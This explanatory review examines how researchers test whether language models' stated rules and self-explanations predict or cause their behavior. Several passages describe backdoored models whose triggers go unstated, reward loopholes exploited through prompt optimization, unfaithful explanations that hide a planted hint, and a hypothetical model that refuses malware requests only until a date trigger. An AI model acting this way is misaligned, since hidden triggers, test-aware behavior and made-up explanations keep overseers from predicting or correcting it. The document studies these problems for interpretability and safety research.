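The large advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a justification does not appear in every study. In Hong and Roth's first study, the two were about equally helpful. Mayne and colleagues found that in the Qwen 3 family, explanations written for the user helped more than the raw reasoning, which was more than five times as long. The passage task may favor reasoning because facts about a passage can be relevant to more than one question. In an example from the later study, the reasoning includes the observation that no Office of Eastern Medicine appears in the passage, and the new question is when that office was founded.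 This comes close to leakage, because the observation would help an observer predict any model that reads the passage carefully.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to news summaries and medical suggestions, where there is no single output to predict. Explanations helped people predict the summaries, but there was much more room for improvement on the medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the method may suit tasks that depend on skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge. This makes sense if skills involve habits that carry over between inputs. For example, a model that says it leaves quotations out of its summaries will probably do the same with the next article, but its explanation of its advice about a headache would be little help in predicting what it would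 recommend for a rash.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked a similar question about people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and tended to prefer the rightmost pair. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behavior using common beliefs about what causes such behavior, without observing the real cause. Outsiders can use the same beliefs, and in several experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it.

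If models explain themselves in this way, another model's explanation should be just as helpful. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new sales employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet emphasized her low salary for someone with a degree. In the second version of the question, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 changed its prediction to staying, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly when they saw its own explanation and incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

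In every family, models' own explanations had a small advantage over other models' explanations, averaging between 1.7 and 4.3 points of NSG. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with other models', so other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Since the observers were already right about 70 percent of the time, the advantage amounts to roughly one more correct prediction per hundred.

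The passage study had similar results. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about 2 points less than those models' own reasoning did (20.3). Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but the 6-point difference overstates its advantage in explaining itself, because predictions of the other models' answers improved less even with their own reasoning. Most of the benefit to an observer seems to come from reasoning about the question that any capable model could supply.

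Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to *privileged access*, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer can't get. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the outsider in each comparison saw only one of the target model's answers. It had not seen how GPT-5.2 assessed other employees, so it could not have learned that GPT-5.2 gives a lot of weight to time at the company. An outsider that had seen hundreds of GPT-5.2's answers might have explained them just as well.

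A different test gives the outsider that opportunity. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behavior and a second model to predict the first model's behavior. Both were trained on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior, and their predictions were then compared on new tasks. The models answered questions such as "What would have been the second character in your response?" rather than writing explanations. If a model has no information about itself beyond what its behavior shows, the second model should predict that behavior equally well.

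In the table below, the first three rows are from Binder and colleagues, and the last two are from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The numbers are percentages of correct predictions. They can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

| What the models predicted | Target model | Target predicting itself | Other model predicting the target |
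|---|---|---|---|
| Simple properties of a short answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| Simple properties of a short answer | GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether pressure from a user would change the answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5 | 76.5 (GPT-4o) |
| Effect of removing a hint from the prompt | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Effect of replacing some internal activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |

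On simple properties, Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own behavior better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it further on another model's answers. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent, although it had not been trained to predict the new behavior.

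They suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then report the property it was asked to predict. This would fit their finding that models could not predict properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write, since a model can't work out a whole review before writing its first word. They also found no advantage when models predicted whether a hint or a question like "Are you sure?" would change their answers.

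Later papers seem to disagree about these results. Mayne and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues as evidence for privileged access, while Karvonen and colleagues cite them for finding none. Both are right about part of the paper. Its main result is the advantage on simple properties, but Karvonen and colleagues refer only to the experiments with hints.

Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-prediction in a test with hints. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether removing it would change the answer, and to what. After the same training, Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers far better than Llama-3.1-8B predicted them. Without training, Qwen3-8B was right only 8.9 percent of the time, so any privileged access it had was of little use until it was trained to make these predictions.

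Karvonen and colleagues then ran the test on a much wider range of behaviors, with nearly the same pair of models. They trained Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 yes-or-no claims about each target model. Each claim was that a particular edit to a prompt would change a particular behavior. Whichever model was the target, the other model judged new claims about it equally well. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. The target model's advantage may be fragile. Or both models may still have been learning the basics of the target's behavior, which would take more examples when the behaviors are so varied, and the advantage might appear only after that.

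The length of the answers may also matter. Li and colleagues' models only had to predict a change in the next word or letter, whereas most of Karvonen and colleagues' claims were about full responses. A model that predicts itself by working out its answer internally should do better on the shorter task. But answer length alone would not explain why Binder and colleagues found no advantage with hints.

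These results conflict less than they appear to, because the outsiders had very different amounts of information. In Mayne and colleagues' comparison, the outsider knew one answer, and the target model's explanation was slightly better. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the outsider had learned from thousands of examples and did as well as the target model. A model could easily explain itself better than an outsider with little information, even if it knows nothing that a well-informed outsider doesn't.

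A model that beats a well-trained outsider at predicting its own behavior may do so without observing itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the two models may differ in their training data or built-in tendencies, and that these differences alone could explain the advantage. A stricter test would use an outsider that closely resembles the target model.

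One of Li and colleagues' experiments comes close to this. They trained several models to describe which inputs activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. The older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, scoring 77.0 against 76.2 when a model graded the descriptions. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues found that explanations improved as the explaining model's internal activations became more like those of the model being explained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also describes an experiment in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their outputs are, no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. If the quality of explanations depends on similarity between models, a close relative of a model may be able to explain it about as well as the model can explain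 itself.

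## Checking the rule itself, without an observer

The same explanations helped one of Hong and Roth's observers about twice as much as the other, so a score that relies on an observer partly measures the observer. An observer can also raise a bad rule's score by departing from the rule. For example, after reading that a model refuses whenever a request mentions a minor, a sensible observer may still predict that the model will help with a child's homework. If the model does help, the rule gets credit for a prediction that contradicts it.

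Removing the observer solves both problems, at least for precise rules. A precise rule makes the same predictions whoever applies it, so nobody's common sense can improve them. A computer can also apply it to tens of thousands of inputs in seconds and count how often it agrees with the target model. If the correct rule is already known, the investigator can instead compare the stated rule with it directly.

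### Running the rule

An investigator can apply a rule like "the input contains the word 'lizard'" by hand, but code is faster and makes fewer mistakes. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used code to check rules stated by GPT-4. They adapted a psychology experiment in which people tried to work out the meaning of a made-up word. Objects varied in size, color and shape, and "wudsy", for example, might mean "blue or small, but not both". GPT-4 read descriptions of objects with their correct labels, stated the rule it had inferred, and then labeled a new set of one to five objects. It did this for 25 sets under each of 112 rules, which produced 2,800 stated rules.

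GPT-3.5 first translated the stated rules into Python. Loo and colleagues then corrected the translations by hand for all 34 simpler puzzles, whose rules combine features with words like "and", "or" and "not". They did the same for a sample of 16 of the 78 harder puzzles, whose rules can depend on the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object".

On the simpler puzzles, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3 percent of the time, but only 15 of its 34 final rules (44.1 percent) reproduced all the correct labels. The first figure measures how well the rules describe GPT-4, and the second measures how often GPT-4 solved the puzzle. Someone who wants to predict GPT-4 needs the first, because a wrong solution can still accurately describe the model that gave it. The gap was wider in the sample of harder puzzles, where the labels agreed with the stated rules 95.5 percent of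 the time but none of the final rules was correct.

| Correct rule | GPT-4's final rule | Correct labels it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| not a circle | triangle or rectangle | 100% |
| blue or green | green, or a blue triangle or rectangle | 95% |
| blue and a circle | large and blue | 85% |
| blue or small | small triangle or rectangle | 70% |
| one of the smallest in the set | large, or a medium triangle, or a small rectangle or triangle | 35% |

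Agreement below 100 percent doesn't necessarily mean a rule is false. For comparison, Loo and colleagues used a program that chooses among explicit logical rules. Its labels agreed with its own top-ranked rule only 90.2 percent of the time, because it makes occasional random errors to imitate people.

High agreement can also be misleading. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a preliminary report from Brown University, raises the possibility that GPT-4 followed the rules it stated, since it wrote each one just before labeling the objects. Loo and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. On the last quarter of the objects in the simpler puzzles, GPT-4 was 98.7 percent accurate when it only had to label them, but 93.4 percent when it also had to state a rule. Asking for the rule seems to have changed the behavior that the rule was meant to describe.

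Asking for the label before the rule doesn't solve the problem, because the label can then influence the rule. The Brown researchers had a small Llama model label an object and then state its rule. When they replaced the label with the opposite one before the model stated its rule, the rule changed about 90 percent of the time. It is safer to ask for the rule in a separate conversation and test it on answers the model gave without having stated any rule.

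Some rules, such as "it becomes more cautious when the user seems upset", are too complicated for a short program but clear enough for a language model to follow. The investigator can give such a rule as an instruction to a second model that hasn't learned the behavior, and count how often its answers match the target model's. This partly brings back the observer, since the second model has to judge which users seem upset. The investigator should therefore also run the second model without the rule, to see how many answers would have matched anyway.

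Biddulph and Carroll use a similar arrangement in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They leave a model's weights unchanged and have a language model repeatedly rewrite its instructions to earn a higher reward. Any strategy that emerges must therefore be in the instructions. In settings where the reward had loopholes, the instructions described in plain language how to exploit them, and Biddulph and Carroll could then delete those descriptions. The instructions are a rule in words that demonstrably produces a behavior, written without any model describing its own behavior.

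### Scoring guesses in two games

Two benchmarks of scientific reasoning test more strictly whether a rule is right. In both, models try to work out a short hidden program's rule, not another language model's, but the same scoring would work for any rule a computer can run.

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) asks models to find a hidden rule about three numbers, such as *x* < *y* < *z*. A model can propose up to 30 sets of numbers and learn whether each fits the rule. It then makes one guess, which it must write as a line of Python to avoid translation errors. The scorer runs the guess and the hidden rule on 64,000 sets of whole numbers, 10,000 sets of random decimals and some hand-designed cases. A single disagreement makes the guess wrong, but different ways of writing the same rule, such as *x* − *y* = *z* and *y* + *z* = *x*, are treated as equivalent.

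This standard is much stricter than measuring percentage agreement. Suppose the hidden rule is *x* ≤ *y* ≤ *z* and the model guesses *x* < *y* < *z*. The two differ only when the numbers never decrease and at least two of them are equal. This happens in 1,600 of the 64,000 whole-number cases, so the guess is right in 97.5 percent of them but still fails. Testing only on the random decimals would probably have missed the error, because they are almost never equal. Banatt and colleagues record such guesses separately as "approximately correct". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested, got 14 of 50 rules exactly right and another 10 approximately right.

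The Eleusis benchmark (2026), from the AI company Hugging Face, is based on a card game in which players try to discover a secret rule about which cards they may play. It lets models state their guesses in English. A model translates each guess into code, and the scorer simulates 100 random continuations of the game, each up to 40 turns long. The guess is correct only if, on every turn, it allows the same cards out of all 52 as the secret rule. Hugging Face decided against comparing the wording of rules, because "alternating colors" and "red follows black, black follows red" mean the same thing. It also decided against having a model judge whether two rules are equivalent, because the judge could be biased or make mistakes on unusual cases.

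The simulations start from the current position in the game, so the benchmark can accept a guess that differs from the secret rule. Suppose the secret rule is "same color as the previous card" and the first card was red. Only red cards can follow, so the benchmark accepts "only red cards". This is fair to the player, but the guess would fail in a new game that began with a black card. The equivalent for a rule about a language model would be to test the rule only on inputs the model will receive, but developers rarely know those in advance.

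Automatic scoring also let Hugging Face check rules that the models had written down but not yet submitted. When models reported 80 percent confidence in a rule, it was often correct only about 20 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro was much better calibrated and eventually found the rule in 97 percent of its games. The best models can work out many simple rules when they are free to experiment, but this doesn't show that they can state the rules behind their own behavior.

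### When a rule is too vague to run

The psychologists who ran the original "wudsy" experiment also asked participants to describe the rules they were using. According to Loo and colleagues, the descriptions were usually much less specific than the rules people seemed to be applying, so the psychologists didn't analyze them. People labeled objects about as accurately as GPT-4 in the simpler puzzles, but there is no human figure to compare with GPT-4's 96.3 percent agreement.

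An investigator has no good way to score a vague rule by running it. Take the rule "it gives shorter answers to rude users". A program would need a definition of rudeness and some idea of how much shorter the answers should be. If the investigator supplies these, the score depends partly on those choices. Counting the rule as a failure would treat a roughly true rule the same as a false one. The investigator could also score the rule only on inputs where its prediction is clear, but like Chen and colleagues' precision score, this can reward a rule that decides very few inputs. Reporting the share of inputs that the rule decides would at least show when this happens.

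An observer can still use the vague rule. Someone who knows that a model is curt with rude users will predict its answers a little better, even without a definition of rudeness. This may be why the studies that run rules with code are about shapes, numbers and cards, while studies with observers cover hiring decisions and medical advice. Scores are cleaner without an observer, but they cover a narrower range of behavior.

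### ArticulateRules

Sherburn and colleagues built the ArticulateRules benchmark, the source of the lizard classifier, to compare models' statements with rules known in advance. They finished most of the work by June 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful. A model has to show that it follows a rule before it has to state it, because a failure to state a rule means little if the model doesn't follow it.

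The benchmark has 29 rule functions, which are templates such as "contains the word *W*" or "ends with the word *W*". Filling in the blanks produces a specific rule. Some templates combine two conditions, and one requires all the words to be in alphabetical order. The model labels ordinary and altered strings of words, then either chooses between two statements of the rule or writes its own.

In one set of tests, the models learned each rule from 64 labeled examples in the prompt. Sherburn and colleagues scored each model on the three rule functions whose ordinary inputs it labeled most accurately. The table shows the percentage of correct responses. Curie is a smaller model from the GPT-3 family.

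| Model | Labeling ordinary inputs | Labeling altered inputs | Choosing between two rules | Writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 72 |
| GPT-3 | 99 | 90 | 45 | 7 |
| Curie | 94 | 76 | 44 | 1 |

GPT-3 labeled inputs almost as well as GPT-4, but it wrote the correct rule in only 7 of 96 attempts, compared with 69 for GPT-4. It also chose between two rules no better than chance. These figures overstate every model's ability, since they cover only the rule functions that were easiest for each model. Curie's 1 percent is harder to interpret than GPT-3's 7 percent because Curie mislabeled about a quarter of the altered inputs, so it may not have been following the intended rule.

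GPT-3 could reliably follow only a few of the 29 rule functions from examples, so Sherburn and colleagues trained it further. They then focused on ten functions for which the trained model correctly labeled more than 90 percent of both ordinary and altered inputs. When they asked the model to write the rules, it failed in all 200 attempts. Each prompt contained 32 labeled examples, although 16 were enough for a person to work out every rule in the benchmark.

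Next, Sherburn and colleagues trained the model on correct statements of nine of these rule functions and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for all ten. It still scored zero on seven of them, and scored 40, 15 and 5 percent on the other three. They suggest, but didn't test, that training on the labels may have amounted to adding a simple classifier at the end of the model's computation, which the model would have no way of describing.

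Some of the wrong answers were close. When the rule was that the input contains "throw" at least three times, the model wrote that the input repeats "throw" and contains "throw". A program following that answer would be wrong only when "throw" appears exactly twice. The answer still scored zero, but running it as code would have shown how much of the rule it captured.

Sherburn and colleagues would have accepted an unexpected rule if it fitted the model's labels on a wide range of inputs, but they found none in the hundreds of answers they read by hand. Each of these answers was either a version of the intended rule or inconsistent with the examples in the prompt. Their willingness to accept other rules still shows that the intended rule is only a stand-in for the model's behavior.

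### Models that learned the behavior in training

GPT-4's success in ArticulateRules may have had little to do with self-knowledge, because the labeled examples were in its prompt and it could have worked out the rule from them as an outsider would. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues ruled this out by asking models about behavior they had learned in training, with no examples in the prompt. For example, they trained models to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code, using data that showed the behavior but never described it. The models trained to gamble then described themselves as risk-seeking, and a model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure. Betley and colleagues call this *behavioral self-awareness*.

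They also trained models with a backdoor, a behavior that appears only if the prompt contains a particular trigger. The models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't state the trigger. Without knowing the trigger, nobody can predict which prompts will produce the behavior. Even the successful descriptions were much less precise than the rules in ArticulateRules. For example, "I take risks" would fit both a model that accepts any gamble and one that gambles only when the odds are good.

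*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can state a whole procedure. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, two small open-weight models, to do four tasks without writing out any reasoning:

- **Sorting:** put a list of four to eight numbers in increasing order.
- **Table lookup:** find the numbers for two Greek letters in a table, subtract the smaller from the larger, and find the color for the result in another table.
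- **Grid game:** move a piece on a four-by-four board, where a player can capture the opponent's piece only when moving from certain "hot" squares.
- **Chess:** find the first move in the solution to a puzzle.

The lookup task makes it unusually clear what a correct explanation should contain. The instructions never mention subtraction, and the tables differ in every example, so a model can't memorize the answers. If it reliably names the right color, it has almost certainly learned to subtract.

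After training, the researchers asked the models to explain their answers. For every task except chess, they also asked the models to state the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the correct rules, judged the responses. The models improved at all four tasks, but their explanations of chess and the grid game didn't improve along with their play. They usually made up reasons. In one explanation of the grid game, a model claimed that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot, which isn't one of the rules.

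Sorting was the exception, but even there the models sometimes claimed to have used alphabetical order. Increasing order is also the obvious guess, and on a version of the lookup task with addition, a model guessed the rule about as often before training as after it.

Both models learned to play the grid game when they could reason in words before each move, but they still couldn't state its rules. Llama began to give incorrect ones, while gpt-oss-20b continued to say that it didn't know the rules.

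A commenter on the study suggests why Betley and colleagues' models did better. A model that learns to choose risky gambles can infer that it is playing a risk-seeking person, which is a familiar type of character, while no familiar character converts Greek letters into numbers and subtracts them. Model size may also matter, since GPT-4o, one of the models Betley and colleagues trained, is much more capable than either model in the later study. The long chess training also damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess. These failures are therefore weak evidence about what larger models can state, or about behavior that models learn from more varied training.

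The models had also learned their tasks narrowly. After learning to sort, for example, they were noticeably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted list. The rule they had learned may therefore not have been quite "put the numbers in increasing order," and a judge that knows only this intended rule could mark a more accurate statement as wrong. Sherburn and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the model's labels on altered inputs before asking for the rule. The same risk exists in auditing games, in which investigators try to discover a behavior that someone else has implanted.

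Running the statement would avoid relying on the intended rule. In the discussion of the 2026 study, Biddulph proposed teaching a model several tasks and then training it to write instructions that let an untrained copy of itself do them. If the model wrote new instructions for each question, it could include the answer, which would be another form of leakage. Biddulph's solution is to use the same instructions for every question, so the model has to write them without seeing the question.

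## The view that a rule must name the cause and not only predict

Suppose Biddulph's proposal worked so well that an untrained copy, following the trained model's instructions, gave the same answer as the trained model to every question. The instructions would perfectly describe what the trained model does, but they could still be wrong about how it does it, since the two copies might reach the same answers in different ways. Researchers who care about how the model reaches its answers consider predicting well necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

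### Two routes to the same answer

A language model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas may answer "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital. Or it may have memorized a list that pairs every city directly with its state's capital. Both kinds of model would give the same answer for every city. If both output the explanation that they first identified the state, it would be true of only one, but observers who read it would predict both equally well. Testing more inputs wouldn't distinguish the models, so this problem is harder than choosing between rules that differ only on inputs nobody has tried.

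Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness rely on an assumption that rules out such cases: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It is fairly safe to assume that models that reason in the same way will give the same answers, which is why wrong predictions count against an explanation. Good predictions would prove faithfulness only with the further assumption that models that give the same answers must reason in the same way. The memorized list is a counterexample to that assumption, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite real ones, in which researchers trained models to mimic another model's decisions while giving different explanations for them.

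They also describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful but entirely false. It highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer, but it actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

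An investigator has to change something inside the model to tell which of the two routes led it to "Austin". Anthropic researchers did this with Claude Haiku 3.5, in an experiment that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses as its benchmark for a good test. They found an internal feature associated with Texas that became active before the model answered. When they suppressed it and put in a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model with a memorized list would have had no Texas step to replace. The researchers found these features using a second model trained to imitate Haiku, but they measured the effect on Haiku itself.

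Joshi and colleagues generalize the point using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The question on the lowest rung is whether two things occur together, on the next whether changing one changes the other, and on the highest whether a particular output would have been different if something inside the model had been different. Evidence from one rung can't establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that about half could be read as going beyond what the method supported.

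Joshi and colleagues note that even if intervening on one set of components changes a behavior, intervening on another set might change it too. Causal evidence therefore also leaves several explanations possible, though fewer than predictive evidence does.

This argument is about explanations that describe steps between input and output, as self-explanations often do. An investigator can test causes in the input, such as misleading parameter names, without examining the model's internals, so the argument does not apply to them.

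### Complete explanations that nobody can read

A purely causal standard has the opposite weakness. Chen and colleagues' printout of a model's weights would get a perfect score, even though no reader can use it. Text can fail in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* presents a hypothetical tool that describes a model's activations in a private code of meaningless syllables, from which a second model can recover the activations perfectly.

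A readable explanation has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it will therefore depart from the model's actual reasoning on some inputs, so anyone who demands strict faithfulness can reject any explanation by finding one such input. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. On this view, an explanation of the answer "Austin" that mentions Texas could be faithful enough even if it omits hundreds of smaller influences.

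### Correct rules that come from guessing

A model can also state the right rule without using any knowledge of itself. In the addition version of the lookup task from *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, the model named the rule about as often before training as after. Addition is an obvious guess from two numbers and a table of results.

The guess was still true. An observer who read it would predict the trained model's behavior well, and an equivalence judge would give it the full score. A lucky guess is as good as a report for someone who only wants to know the rule. But a lucky guess gives no reason to trust the model's next statement about itself, which may concern a rule that nobody would guess.

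The obvious control is to ask the untrained model the same question and credit only the difference. Suppose it names the rule 40 percent of the time before training and 45 percent after. Training then accounts for 5 points, but it may have only made the model more likely to state a rule of any kind. A better control is to train one copy of the model to add and another to subtract. If both copies answer "addition", their answers are guesses. The answers must depend on what the copies learned if each names its own rule.

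*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that evidence from inside a model needs the same kind of control. Each multiple-choice question in the study came with a sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested gave the expert as the reason in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. The transcripts can't show whether the models made up an explanation from the answer alone or whether the expert's opinion influenced the explanation without appearing in it.

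Eftekharizadeh therefore searched the activations for a pattern that encoded which option the expert had picked. In the most promising case, most of the apparent evidence that the explanation depended on the expert came from the procedure used to derive this pattern. Editing the pattern affected the explanation more than editing a comparable random pattern did. But editing a pattern derived by the same procedure from scrambled labels, which no longer encoded the expert's real choice, produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect. The random-pattern control alone would not have revealed this. The fourth model passed the stricter scrambled-label test on one measure, though the edits compared were of unequal size.

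### Rules for single neurons

The best-documented case of rules that predict without naming a cause comes from research on single neurons, the small units that produce a model's activations. "This neuron activates on years" is a stated rule about one part of a model, and researchers can score it much as they score rules about a whole model.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, scored explanations of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so it is a simulatability score for a neuron. Of the 307,200 neurons, over 1,000 had explanations that scored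 at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

OpenAI's team acknowledged in its summary of the work that the explanations covered only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. A neuron that activates on periods might help capitalize the next word or count sentences. The explanation "activates on periods" would score equally well in either case.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They began with an observational test, collecting sentences for each neuron that contained either words that fit its explanation or text that activated it. Only 64 percent of the words that fit an explanation activated its neuron, and only half of the text that activated a neuron fit its explanation. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week,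 did not activate on "Thursday" in one test sentence. Explanations paired with random neurons did far worse, so the original explanations contained some information.

The high scores had hidden these errors because Bills and colleagues had scored each explanation on just ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as activating on "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but only a passage containing "2001" would expose the error. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5 percent.

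Huang and colleagues then tested the explanations by intervention. For example, a model given "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If some neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with the ones they had when the model was given "The year after 2000 is" should change the output to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran similar tests with numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their high-scoring explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, so the explanations were little help in deciding which neurons to edit.

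Correlations can still help find causes. In the same tests, neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects than neurons chosen by their explanations. Part of the problem may also be that a single neuron is too small a unit. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing one neuron changed the model's behavior, so an explanation could have been right about a neuron and still failed the test.

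Later researchers mostly moved from neurons to features, which are patterns across many neurons. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used two tests to evaluate descriptions of neurons and features from four small models. In the input test, a language model used a feature's description to write some sentences that should activate it and others that should not. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while its model was writing, and a judge given only the description had to pick the resulting text from three sets.

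Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test. On the output test for one group of features from Gemma-2 2B, the judge picked the right text 49 percent of the time using these descriptions and 57 percent using descriptions based on the words a feature promotes, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Combining both kinds of evidence usually worked best. For example, one feature activated on text about business competition, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Neither observation alone shows that the feature is about trade wars and bidding wars.

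The gap remains in recent work with AI agents, which often found features that detected a concept well but gave little control over whether the model wrote about it. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the one feature, among 131,072, that best matched a concept such as Portuguese. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing features that activate on the concept and not on similar text, close to the 98.9 for features that experts had chosen. But when Tan and colleagues amplified the chosen features to see whether the model would write about the concept, the best agent scored 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts.

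### What a predictive rule is good for

People who score explanations by prediction can accept all of this and reply that they were never describing the model's internals. Hong and Roth use simulatability to measure how useful an explanation is, and Poché and colleagues say it shifts attention away from internal faithfulness. In the Dallas example, the rule "it answers with the capital of the city's state" is true of both models. One model's explanation was false only because it included a claim about the intermediate steps.

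This reply has a precedent in the philosophy of science. Bas van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism*, set out in 1980, holds that a scientific theory should be *empirically adequate*, meaning that it fits everything observable. Scientists who accept a theory believe that it is adequate and commit to working with it, but they need not believe its claims about things nobody can observe. If two theories are equally adequate, scientists may choose the simpler or more convenient one without treating its simplicity or convenience as evidence that it is true.

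Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, apply this to machine learning. They propose keeping a readable set of rules alongside a model and revising the rules whenever they fail to predict what the model does. They demonstrate it on a small neural network that predicts the age of abalone, a shellfish. The rules must match every recorded output, but Müller and colleagues don't claim that the rules show the network's true reasoning, and they accept that very different rules could match equally well.

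Requiring a stated rule to match every recorded output is both too strict and too weak. A rule that is right 99 percent of the time would fail, and a rule that passes could still be wrong about new inputs, which are the reason for using probes. Müller and colleagues also assume that the model never changes, but developers often update language models.

Van Fraassen's argument is strongest for things that are impossible to observe, so it applies less well to models, because anyone with access to a model's weights can record its activations and change them. An empiricist should count the results among the observations that a good explanation has to fit. Müller and colleagues partly do this by recording which inputs seem to have influenced each decision, which reduces the number of rules that fit.

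Whether a rule must name the cause depends on its use. A hospital deciding which cases to leave to a model needs to know where the model will be wrong, so a rule that predicts its errors is enough. A predictive rule is also enough for a user choosing between two models or a developer writing a warning about a known fault. A regulator who suspects that a hiring model discriminates needs to know whether gender affects its decisions, but can test this by changing the gender on the applications.

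Anyone who wants to change the model needs more than a rule that predicts its answers. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, a developer might edit what the model has stored about Texas. A model that first finds the state Dallas is in and then that state's capital would now answer "Houston", while one that memorized a list of cities and capitals would still say "Austin". Joshi and colleagues suggest that such edits require the most precise knowledge of a model's internals, and that steering a model toward a broad concept requires less.

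Knowing the cause also matters when nobody can collect the relevant probe inputs. A developer may want to know what a model will do when it is confident that no one is testing it, but every probe is a test. A rule that fits all the tests is weak evidence about that untested behavior unless the developer also knows whether the behavior depends on the model detecting a test.

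## When several rules fit the tested behavior

If a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, at least two rules will fit its behavior equally well until someone observes it outside a test. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this problem in 1955 with the invented word *grue*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit all these observations, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

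A language model could easily have a grue-like behavior, even though nobody believes that emeralds are grue. Suppose a model has refused every request for malware during testing. "It refuses requests for malware" fits the results, and so does "it refuses requests for malware unless the prompt gives a date after 2027". A developer could train the second behavior into a model as a backdoor. A malware request that gives a date after 2027 would distinguish these two rules, whereas no input would distinguish the two models that answered "Austin" by different routes.

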